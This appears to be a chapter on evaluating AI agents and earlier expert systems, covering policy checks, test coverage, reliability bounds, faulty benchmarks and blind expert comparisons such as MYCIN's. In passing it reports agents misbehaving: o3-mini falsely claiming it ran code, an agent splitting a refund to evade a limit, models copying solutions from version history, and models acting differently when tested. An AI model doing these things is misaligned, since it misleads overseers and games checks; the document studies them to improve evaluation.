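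A good benchmark score does not show that an agent obeyed the policy. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that the checks in τ³-bench, the next version, do not cover every applicable rule. After relabelling the runs, the researchers found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by the small model GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their labels matched a human check in 27 of 30 runs, so the exact counts are uncertain, but with errors at that rate, most runs by each model would still contain a violation.

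The checker can have bugs too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) checked 1,980 older τ-bench runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet against seven rules that forbade particular completed actions, such as cancelling certain bookings. The original labelling program had matched some actions with the results of unrelated ones, and the researchers discovered this only when they wrote every rule again independently. The corrected labels show 252 violations. A checker is a more promising target for formal proof than an agent, since it is a small program with exact rules. *Tether* (2026), a verified policy engine for monitoring agents, takes this approach.

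### Requirements about the procedure

While working on MMU FDIR, Rushby and Crow noticed a type of requirement they had overlooked. Some systems must follow a prescribed procedure, such as switching off a component before testing it. Checking only the final state would miss a skipped step.

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue for similar checks on agents. They wrote 133 yes-or-no questions about the steps that agents should take in 20 research tasks, and had a language model answer them from the full record of each run. The compliance score is the percentage of questions answered yes, and a weighted version gives the riskier steps more influence:

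weighted score = 100 × Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of question i, and aᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

One task asked for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers aged over 28 in a particular race. GPT-4.1 got the right answer but scored 84 for compliance because it added up the points without using the required code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for following the procedure almost perfectly but got the answer wrong. o3-mini scored 25 because it skipped the race calendar, picked the wrong race and falsely reported running the code.

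The language model judges agreed with human answers at least 94% of the time, but the study is small. A checklist can also penalise harmless shortcuts, such as GPT-4.1's mental arithmetic here, as well as dangerous ones. A skipped step should count as a breach of a minimum requirement when nobody can easily check the result afterwards or when the action can't be undone. An agent that deletes a customer's account without first opening the record has done something wrong even if it deletes the right account.

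### Refunds and misleading statements

The shop's agent from the previous section is instructed to ask a manager before refunding any order over $500. This instruction works well as a minimum requirement. A check can read the order's value and look for the manager's approval in the database before it releases any money. It should not accept the agent's statement that a manager agreed.

If the check considers only the size of each payment, an agent could refund a $600 order in two payments of $300. The check must therefore use the value of the whole order or add up earlier payments. If several agents share the work, it also needs a record of what all of them have done. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system called FORGE that can enforce limits of this type, including ones that depend on earlier events or other agents' actions. The check must also cover every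 way the agent can pay a customer. An agent that can issue store credit or use the payment system directly could bypass a limit that applies only to the refund tool.

Once those gaps are closed, the shop can be confident that the agent won't make an unapproved refund over the limit, whatever the model does. The check does not ensure that customers get the refunds they are owed, which falls under the desired requirement.

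Suppose the shop also requires that the agent never mislead a customer. No database field records whether a customer has formed a false belief. An agent can mislead someone with a true statement, for instance by saying a jacket is returnable without mentioning that the return period ends that night. Whether this is misleading depends on what the customer already knew and was likely to infer.

Rushby faced a similar problem with programs that classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, since no independent specification defines the correct classification. He responded by specifying a few cases where the program must not go wrong. For example, if an aircraft's fire-control radar has locked on to you, the program must classify it as hostile regardless of other evidence. The shop could similarly require that the agent never quote a price that differs from the one in the database, and never tell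 a customer that a refund has gone through when the payment records contain none. Software can check both rules once it has identified the relevant claim in the agent's message, though identifying the claim may require a language model. These rules would prevent some of the worst cases, but they would not catch the error with the jacket.

Another language model could judge the whole conversation instead, but *CompliBench* (2026), a test of such judges, found that most models still struggled to detect and locate violations of company guidelines in longer conversations. The guidelines may also be at fault. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that ambiguity in a policy can look like an error by the agent, and "mislead" is a very ambiguous term.

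*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) argues that the people who use an application must turn their goals into tests, because a model's general benchmark scores can't establish that it suits their purpose. Both authors work for Monitaur, an AI governance company, but their argument fits this case. The shop's staff know which omissions lead to complaints and can write rules against the common ones. For the rest, they would have to set a target, such as no more than one misleading conversation in a thousand, and have people read a sample of conversations. The requirement is therefore a desired one, even though it is worded as "never".

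## Test cases, coverage and the limits of testing

A shop that will accept one misleading conversation in a thousand has to find out whether its agent stays within that limit. The direct way is to run the agent on test cases and count the failures. Builders of expert systems did the same, and they had to decide which cases to run and how much passing them all would prove.

### Choosing cases by function and by structure

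In functional testing, the tester picks cases from the description of what a program should do. Structural testing uses the program's code instead, and the tester picks cases to exercise all its parts.

Rushby's grocery packer illustrates the difference between structural and functional testing. Its faulty rule kept adding small items until a bag held 24, although 15 of the heaviest weigh 30 pounds, enough to break the bag. A structural tester who only wants every rule to run could pack one small item and see nothing wrong. A functional tester would start from the weight limit, try the heaviest items and find the error at the fifteenth. But a functional tester may never think of the situation that a rarely used rule handles. Rushby judged random testing the most effective strategy for ordinary software, followed by functional and then structural testing, and recommended using all three.

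The least demanding form of structural testing requires every statement to run at least once, and a stricter one requires every decision to go both ways. The strictest requires testers to run every path, meaning every possible sequence of steps from start to finish. A program with a loop has infinitely many paths, so testers run only a selection, such as those that go round the loop zero times, once and many times.

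High coverage can require few tests. Rushby cites an experiment on ten small programs in which about 13 random inputs per program were enough, on average, to exercise 93% of the branches. This is a reason not to be too impressed by a coverage figure. Only testing every possible input is guaranteed to expose a fault in every faulty program.

Rushby suggested testing every rule in a rule base with at least one case in which it runs and one in which it does not. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, went further and generated the cases automatically. Their method works out which inputs affect each output and at what values the output changes, uses this to build a nearly exhaustive set of cases, and then cuts the set to a manageable size. After experts rate the system's answers, each rule gets the average rating of the cases that used it, so the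 builders can see which rules to rewrite.

### Why paths are hard to define

In an ordinary program, the programmer writes the steps in order and marks each branch with an explicit test. Nobody writes out the paths through a rule base, because the engine selects the next rule from those whose conditions hold.

One way to reconstruct them is to draw an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first supplies a fact that the second needs. Rushby and Crow explain why this goes wrong. Consider two rules:

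- if a and b then x and z
- if x and not z then d

The first rule supplies x, so it gets an arrow to the second, even though it also supplies z, which stops the second rule from running. Another proposal was to draw an arrow only if running one rule makes the next one ready to run. With the rules "if a and b then x" and "if x and y then z", that depends on whether y is already known, and therefore on everything that ran earlier, which can't be determined from the two rules alone.

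A list of the rules that ran also does not always show whether the program performed a test. In MMU FDIR, NASA's prototype expert system for a jet backpack, certain rules run only when a control unit fails its backup test. If the unit passes, none of them runs and the program moves on, so the list looks the same as if the program had skipped the test.

### Testing NASA's fault-handling prototype

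Rushby and Crow counted 104 rules in MMU FDIR, a demonstration program that never flew. Pilots of the real backpack handled faults themselves. The program also assumed that the two control units shared information about their condition, which the real ones apparently did not. Its developers had not tested it exhaustively, which suited Rushby and Crow because they wanted a program that might still contain errors.

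For each command, such as a turn or a forward movement, the program looks up which of the 24 thrusters should fire and checks whether the control units are sending the matching signals. If they aren't, it tests both units in backup mode and selects one that works, or calls for help if neither does.

Rushby and Crow divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, so that one member could stand for the rest. They used the code to find inputs that follow the same route through the rules, and the documentation to find inputs that should have the same result. This gave them eleven groups. One had no command, one had several commands at once, and one had a single command with both units healthy. The other eight had a single command and a faulty unit, and differed in which units worked in backup mode and which one the program tested first. A test generator produced thousands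 of cases, enough to cover seven groups exhaustively. The other four groups got two to five cases each.

The program misbehaved in four of the eleven groups:

- With no command, any firing thruster is a fault. The program had rules for this situation, but they sent it into the endless loop that broke its first minimum requirement.
- With several commands at once, no rule applied, so the program reported that everything was working without having tested anything. Serious faults could go unnoticed.
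- In two of the groups with a faulty unit, it announced that both units had failed before it had tested the second one. It then finished the tests and recovered correctly.

The failure with several commands is the most worrying, because the real backpack accepted commands to turn and move at the same time. The authors had assumed a single command and said so in the documentation, but no rule checked the assumption. The program also accepted commands that made no sense. In one trial, the automatic attitude hold was on while its gyro was off, and only one of the two thrusters needed on side A was firing, but the program reported that both sides were sound.

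Rushby and Crow then mapped the paths through the recovery rules for one side of the backpack. They found four real paths, which matched their functional groups, and eight that the map allowed but the program could never follow. Two of the eight existed only because the authors had recorded the same fact in two different ways.

None of these tests would have exposed the program's dependence on the order of its rules, because they never changed that order. Rushby and Crow discovered the problem when the program's behaviour did not match their reading of the code, and they reordered facts and rules until they understood why. They recommended adding a testing mode to the CLIPS language that would put tied rules in random order.

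They also rewrote the program in BASIC, a simple conventional programming language, leaving out seven rules about tanks and thrusters. The new version took about 100 lines, while the 97 rules it replaced took 1,467. Most of those rules just stored the entries of a table. The comparison favours BASIC because the task was a fixed procedure that needed no expert judgement, and Rushby and Crow call the task an unfortunate choice for a rule language. MYCIN would not have shrunk in the same way. Still, the rewrite suggests that it is worth asking whether a simple program would do the job before testing a complicated one.

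### Old cases and new cases

After a change to the program, the MYCIN team reran its library of old cases, a practice software engineers call regression testing. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the team's book, explains that a new rule can interact unexpectedly with old ones and spoil the advice on cases the program used to handle well.

A library of this kind is a poor measure of how good the program is. By 1973 the team had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and revised the rules whenever a problem appeared. Suppose the program had originally handled 70 of the hundred correctly, and the team had fixed the other 30 by writing a narrow rule for each. The program would then score 100% on the library, but if the narrow rules applied to nobody else, it would still get only about 70% of new patients right. The team's real corrections were presumably more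 general, but the team couldn't tell from the library how much more. They therefore wanted randomly selected patients for their formal studies.

The team behind R1, a program that configured VAX computers, used each batch of test orders both to improve the program and to judge it, and never tested a finished version separately. According to Rushby, 12 experts were supposed to examine 50 orders at a time, with corrections between rounds, until the program was good enough. In practice, each round used only the ten latest orders, many of them trivial. After five rounds, the team accepted R1 for routine use. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Some of those changes may have been matters of taste, since the experts had disagreed among themselves about the right configuration.

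### What a clean result proves

Suppose a program fails each case with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small n the exact bound is a little lower than 3/n.

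| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To be confident that it had met its target, the shop would need to read 3,000 conversations without finding a misleading one. If it found one, it would need to read about 4,700 in total. Rushby complained that formal evaluations of expert systems used very few cases, citing ten for MYCIN and 50 for R1. Even with perfect scores on those cases, MYCIN could still have had a failure rate of 26%, and R1 almost 6%.

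The formula works only if the tests are independent and representative. Rewording one complaint 3,000 times does not produce 3,000 independent tests. The cases must also resemble real use, because a program's reliability depends on who is using it. In Rushby's example, a text editor has a 97% chance of running for eight hours without failing when a secretary uses it, but only 83% when a hacker does. Deliberately difficult cases are good for finding errors, but the bound does not apply to them because they are not representative. Strictly speaking, the test count also starts again whenever someone changes the program.

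For the most critical systems, testing would take impossibly long. Designers of flight-control systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing to that standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that the known statistical shortcuts do not help. One shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and run them together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if they share an error that makes both fail once in 10 million hours, the pair will fail about a thousand times as often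 as the calculation predicts. Ruling out such an error would require the same tests that the second version was meant to avoid.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. If we know only that a system has run for t hours without failing, we should estimate its chance of surviving another s hours at roughly t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only about even odds of surviving the next thousand. Careful development and mathematical proof can add confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could show that these methods add enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

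Both papers argue that nobody could establish such reliability by testing, though neither denies that a program could have it. The argument does not depend on how the program works inside, so it applies to language model agents too.

### Coverage without rules

Rule coverage does not apply to language model agents, since a language model has no rules to count. Counting weights instead would not help, because in many models nearly every weight contributes to every answer, so a single test would "cover" almost the whole model.

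Structural testing still works for the ordinary code around the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services, that records every step the agent takes, replaces the model with a stand-in that gives fixed replies, and automatically checks that the expected steps occurred. A test for the shop could fix the model's reply as a request for a $40 refund, then check that the code calls the refund tool with that amount. These tests are fast and repeatable and make bugs easier to locate, but they cannot show whether the real model would have asked for the refund.

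Functional testing transfers better. The shop can divide its situations into groups, much as Rushby and Crow divided the backpack's inputs. If it distinguishes six kinds of request, four order sizes, three delivery statuses, and whether the tools are working, it has 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 scenarios. The order sizes should include $500 and $500.01, to test the limit for manager approval. MMU FDIR's failures suggest more scenarios: a blank message, a tool that returns nothing, and a customer who asks for three things at once.

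The weak point is the assumption that all members of a group behave alike. It was reasonable for MMU FDIR, where the same rules handled the whole group. But an agent may handle a complaint correctly and then mishandle the same complaint with a spelling mistake. Each scenario therefore needs several wordings, and the list of scenarios can never be complete, because customers can type whatever they like.

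### Running the same test again

Each scenario also needs several runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. This matters to a shop whose customers keep making the same request.

An average of 90% can describe two very different agents, however. One might have a 90% chance on every task. Another might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. For k runs of each task, the average chance of an unbroken series of successes is:

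(1/N) × Σ pᵢᵏ

Here N is the number of tasks and pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i. With eight runs, the first agent scores 43% and the second scores 90%. The second is much easier to use safely because the shop can give the tenth kind of task to a person.

The original τ-bench paper (Yao et al., 2024) introduced this measure for agents. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its score for eight successes in a row was below 25% on the retail tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, but a single-run score still doesn't measure how consistently an agent completes the same task.

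Repeated runs do not replace new cases. If the shop runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, it learns a lot about those 300 scenarios, but it cannot treat the 30,000 runs as the independent tests that the 3/n bound requires. The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for a model that can distinguish the two.

Regression testing is even more important for agents than it was for MYCIN, because a new model replaces everything the agent has learned, whereas a new rule changed one part of a rule base. But one failure in a rerun no longer proves that something has broken. An agent that passes a test 95% of the time will pass 18 or fewer runs out of 20 about a quarter of the time, even if nobody has changed anything. Developers therefore have to run each case enough times to compare success rates.

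### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

The calculations so far assume that the tester can recognise a failure. Public benchmarks for agents contain hundreds of tasks, usually graded by software. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two conditions for trusting the results. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should pass an agent if and only if it has completed the task.

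τ-bench's airline tasks broke the first condition. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which collects published figures on benchmark faults, includes a pass rate of 38% on those tasks. The agent that achieved it did nothing at all. Where a task calls for a refusal, the right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that never acts can succeed without any ability at all.

Graders break the second condition when they fail agents that have done the work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software, and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had completed the task, and in 4.7% the task was impossible. One impossible task was to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data. The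 error rate ranged from 0 of 24 verdicts on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 5 of 23 on WebArena, where graders often compare the wording of answers. The audit covered only failures, so it could not detect undeserved passes.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which an AI agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings. If that proportion held for all the major findings, the true share of faulty tasks would be nearer a fifth. The reported share was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%, where grading often depends on another model's judgement. On eight benchmarks, the auditing agent also read records of agents attempting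 the tasks. Reading the tasks alone had caught only about half of the major faults it found with the records. Similarly, checking the text of a rule base and running the program exposed different errors.

SWE-bench Verified shows how long such faults can persist. Agents must fix real bugs in open-source software, and each fix is graded with tests that the agent cannot see. Three experts reviewed each of the benchmark's 500 tasks before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some of the hidden tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

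The same benchmark can be too generous. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software projects behind some of the tasks reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, even after METR adjusted for their strictness, since they approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some of their objections concerned code quality, which the hidden tests do not measure but which matters to a company that wants usable code.

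### Leaked answers

MYCIN's team knew which cases they had used to revise the rules, but developers of language models often do not know which benchmark tasks were in the training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or the original human fix. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the instructions alone. In its written reasoning for one of these tasks, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the instructions did not, and linked it to a later release of the software.

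OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but that recommendation did not last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. Keeping a task out of the training data would not have prevented this, since the models found the answers during the test.

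The shop can avoid much of this trouble by writing its own cases from unpublished customer records and making sure the agent's tools cannot reach the answers. It should also set aside some cases that nobody uses to adjust the agent's instructions. Once the staff have used one of those cases to fix a problem, they should move it to the regression library and replace it with a new one.

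## Blind comparison with human experts

A test case needs an answer to score against. If a shop's agent refunds the wrong amount, evaluators can find the error in the payment records. MYCIN's builders had no comparable record to check, because the program recommended antibiotics before anyone had identified the bacteria. They asked specialists to judge the advice instead, and needed three studies to work out how to do it fairly.

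### Three attempts to grade MYCIN

In the first study, which Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Each specialist ran one case on the program and read printouts of the other 14. Their approval rating was just under 75%.

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes the flaws in this study. The judges knew the advice came from a computer, and seemed to hold it to a different, perhaps stricter, standard than they would a colleague's. They complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout. They also worked where the program had been developed, so their approval did not show that the advice would suit regions with different prescribing habits and patterns of drug resistance. Nobody knew whether 75% was a good score, because the judges had not rated any humans.

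The second study, in the mid-1970s, fixed some of these problems. Its ten judges, five of them from outside Stanford, received copies of the patients' charts and a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. The judges also still knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that you would have to see the patient to know how sick he was. The team had refined the rules considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%. The team had wanted 90% before letting doctors use the program on patients, and began to wonder whether specialists would give anyone a score that high.

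The third study hid MYCIN's prescriptions among those written by people (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten meningitis patients from a county hospital's records. All were hard to diagnose, and they included at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment, and MYCIN worked from the same summaries. Counting the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

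The team put the prescriptions in a standard format and a random order, then sent them to eight specialists at other institutions who had published on meningitis. These judges did not know that one prescriber was a program. They wrote their own treatment for each patient and marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two marks as acceptance.

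| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
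| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, ahead of a faculty average of 55.5%. Most judges accepted its treatment in 70% of cases, which was no higher than the figure of about 75% in the earlier studies, although the disease, patients and judges were all different. But the human scores showed that 70% was good by the standards of the field.

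### How much the result proves

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. If one judge had changed their mind about two of MYCIN's prescriptions, the scores would have been tied.

Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers (F = 3.29, with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01). An F test compares the variation between the prescribers' average scores with the variation within each prescriber's scores. A high F value means equally good prescribers would rarely get such different averages, but it doesn't show which prescribers differ. The student alone accounts for about half of the variation between prescribers. The published figures imply that two prescribers' scores had to differ by about 22 ratings to count as significantly different in the team's follow-up test, and only the student was that far behind MYCIN.

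The degrees of freedom also suggest that the test treated the judges, not the patients, as the sample. With one total per judge, the ten prescribers have 80 scores, and the second number is 80 − 10 = 70. With one total per patient, they would have 100 scores, and the second number would be 90. The test therefore gives some idea of how the scores might vary with eight other judges, but little idea of how MYCIN would do on ten other patients, which matters more to a hospital.

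The results depended heavily on one patient with tuberculous meningitis, who accounted for five of the seven missed pathogens. Without that patient, at least seven of the ten prescribers would have missed no pathogens, and MYCIN's clean record would have looked ordinary. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few and explained that the judges did not have time to rate more.

The judges also disagreed a great deal. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings and found that two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59.1% of the time. Since the judges accepted 53.5% of all prescriptions, two people accepting that share at random would agree about 50.2% of the time. A common statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

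κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The eight judges did not reach a two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions, compared with about 71 expected if they had tossed a coin for every verdict.

Letsinger looked for a pattern that might explain the disagreement. The disagreement did not come from a few odd cases or prescribers, and strict judges disagreed with lenient ones no more than with other strict judges. Some judges seemed to belong to the same school of thought, but the effect was slight. Judges also contradicted themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings. In 15, a judge rejected a treatment identical to their own recommendation, and in 22 a judge rated identical treatments differently. Some judges apparently also considered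 the doses shown on the forms, despite instructions to rate only the choice of drugs.

This much disagreement pulls everyone's score towards the middle, which makes it harder to tell a mediocre prescriber from an excellent one. The study is therefore stronger evidence that MYCIN performed in the same broad range as the Stanford specialists than that it outperformed them.

Letsinger also scored each judge by matching the judge's own treatments to the prescriptions the other judges had rated. The judges averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than any of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN. They may have had an unfair advantage, since they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

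### Two gold standards

A gold standard is the answer, or the panel of judges, used to score a system's output. The MYCIN team considered two gold standards, what turned out to be true and what experts would say given the same information as the program. The table's last column uses the first standard, and the other columns use the second.

The judges' approval and the coverage of treatable pathogens rank the prescribers differently. Faculty 5 never missed a treatable pathogen but had the lowest approval of any specialist, while Faculty 1 had the highest approval and missed one. MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of the judges in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin for an infection that penicillin would have covered. In one of these cases, four judges also chose penicillin alone, but the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the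 organism.

Grading prescriptions against the true answer can mislead because it rewards luck and excessive caution. A doctor who gives every patient several powerful antibiotics will seldom miss a pathogen, but will expose patients to unnecessary side effects. The county hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A rare organism that no specialist would have suspected can also make a sensible prescription look wrong. The patient's recovery is no better as a standard, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite a poor one.

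Sometimes the expert's decision changes the outcome. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives the example of a bank that withdraws its support from a company because an expert predicts trouble. If the company is in trouble a year later, the withdrawal may be part of the reason. A program that agreed with the expert would then score well for predicting trouble that the expert's own prediction had helped to cause.

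Expert opinion avoids the problem of hindsight, but experts can be wrong. Validation of one system for selecting staff revealed test cases in which the reference expert had missed or misread something. Scoring the system against that expert would have counted some of its correct answers as errors. Blinding does not solve this problem, since it removes only the bias that comes from knowing who wrote an answer. That bias can favor or penalize the computer, though O'Keefe and O'Leary thought judges were more likely to expect too much of it. The AI researcher B. Chandrasekaran called this error the "super-human fallacy".

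The standard for judging an agent depends on its task. Evaluators can check a flight booking against the booking database, but a legal memo may have no true answer to check against for years. Expert opinion is then the only practical standard, and the evaluation should report how often the experts agree.

### INTERNIST-I and the journal's hard cases

INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, attempted to diagnose patients across all of internal medicine. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases and scored each by how well it explained the patient's findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each article, an expert discussant works through a difficult case from Massachusetts General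 Hospital, and the pathologists then reveal the diagnosis. Each case therefore provides both a correct diagnosis and an expert's diagnosis to compare with the program's.

The researchers had used many of these cases to improve the program, so they took new ones from 1969. Of the 42 they reviewed, they kept the 19 whose main diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. A correct answer could be a firm diagnosis or the top entry on an unresolved list.

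| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Journal's discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program was close to the hospital's doctors but well behind the discussants. However, the test favored the program by excluding 23 of the 42 cases, each of which had a main diagnosis missing from its knowledge base. Miller and colleagues reasoned that these cases would not have been a fair test, because a program can't name a disease it has no record of. Excluding them makes sense for finding faults in the program's reasoning, but a doctor with a new patient doesn't know whether the diagnosis is in the knowledge base. On the full set, INTERNIST-I could have got every main diagnosis in at most 19 cases.

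Members of the project also read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the cases. Entering a case meant translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary of about 3,550 terms, and knowing the diagnosis could have influenced which findings they chose, even if they tried to be fair.

Miller and colleagues wrote that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use, and that cases of this kind should not be used to validate a program for that purpose. INTERNIST-I's most common error, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong disease and then stop searching for the real cause.

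The choice of test cases can distort any percentage score. O'Keefe and O'Leary call figures such as "90% correct" meaningless without information about the test cases. In a typical year about 96% of American firms do not go bankrupt, so a program that never predicts bankruptcy would be about 96% correct but useless, because it would miss every firm that does.

### Language models on the same series

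Researchers have continued to use the journal's cases to test language models. An early study, *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4 75 consecutive cases, and the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22% of them.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, combined this series with a blind comparison. Their agent, Dr. CaBot, searches more than 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers and writes a discussion of a case in the style of the journal's experts. Five physicians received pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the human expert, and correctly identified which was which in only 16 of 62 trials.

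The physicians gave 16 correct answers, when guessing would have produced about 31. This suggests that they noticed a difference between CaBot's writing and the experts' but drew the wrong conclusion from it, although the researchers conclude that they could not distinguish the two. One physician thought a CaBot discussion had "human speech patterns" and the human expert's had "AI speech patterns".

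CaBot gives its model two published discussions of similar cases whose style it should imitate, and its instructions discourage bullet points and concluding sections. MYCIN's evaluators also disguised the source, but they put every prescription into the same short format, so judges could assess only the choice of treatment. CaBot's judges read full essays, so good writing could have raised its scores.

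While still blinded, the physicians rated 44 of the discussions for overall quality, justification, citations and how well they would engage a learner. CaBot got higher ratings on all four. This result is much more impressive than INTERNIST-I's. However, three of the five physicians were still residents, whereas all of MYCIN's judges had published on the disease. Two physicians scored the same case only four times, so the study provides little evidence of how much they disagreed.

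The training data may also have included the answers to published cases, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Buckley and colleagues used the most recent cases for the blind comparison, and found that models did about as well on cases published after their training data ended as on older ones. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the models' performance.

Another test of CaBot used referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases. These letters were much less likely to have been in its training data. CaBot named the correct category of disease in 50 cases, but for 46 of the patients the "correct" answer was only the specialists' leading theory. A case description can also give away the answer even if the model has never seen it before, and in a subset of 26 cases where the letter did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named the right category in just 10.

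Other recent evidence is mixed. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that a model outperformed a baseline of hundreds of physicians in five experiments. The model also gave better second opinions than physicians on randomly selected emergency patients at triage, first examination and admission. Random selection answers one of the main objections to the MYCIN and INTERNIST-I studies, because it means the cases were not handpicked.

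In April 2026, however, the hospital group Mass General Brigham announced a study of 21 models with less favorable results. All reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given the full information, but they did consistently badly at the earlier step of listing the possible diagnoses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, medical students scored the answers on 29 standard cases against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

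The studies used different models, cases and gold standards, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A list of possible diagnoses has no single true answer, as a final diagnosis does, so it has to be compared with someone's idea of a good list. CaBot's lists impressed physicians who read them as essays, while the 21 models' lists did badly against a reference book. A hospital would need to know which of these judgements better predicts whether doctors order the right tests.

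### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

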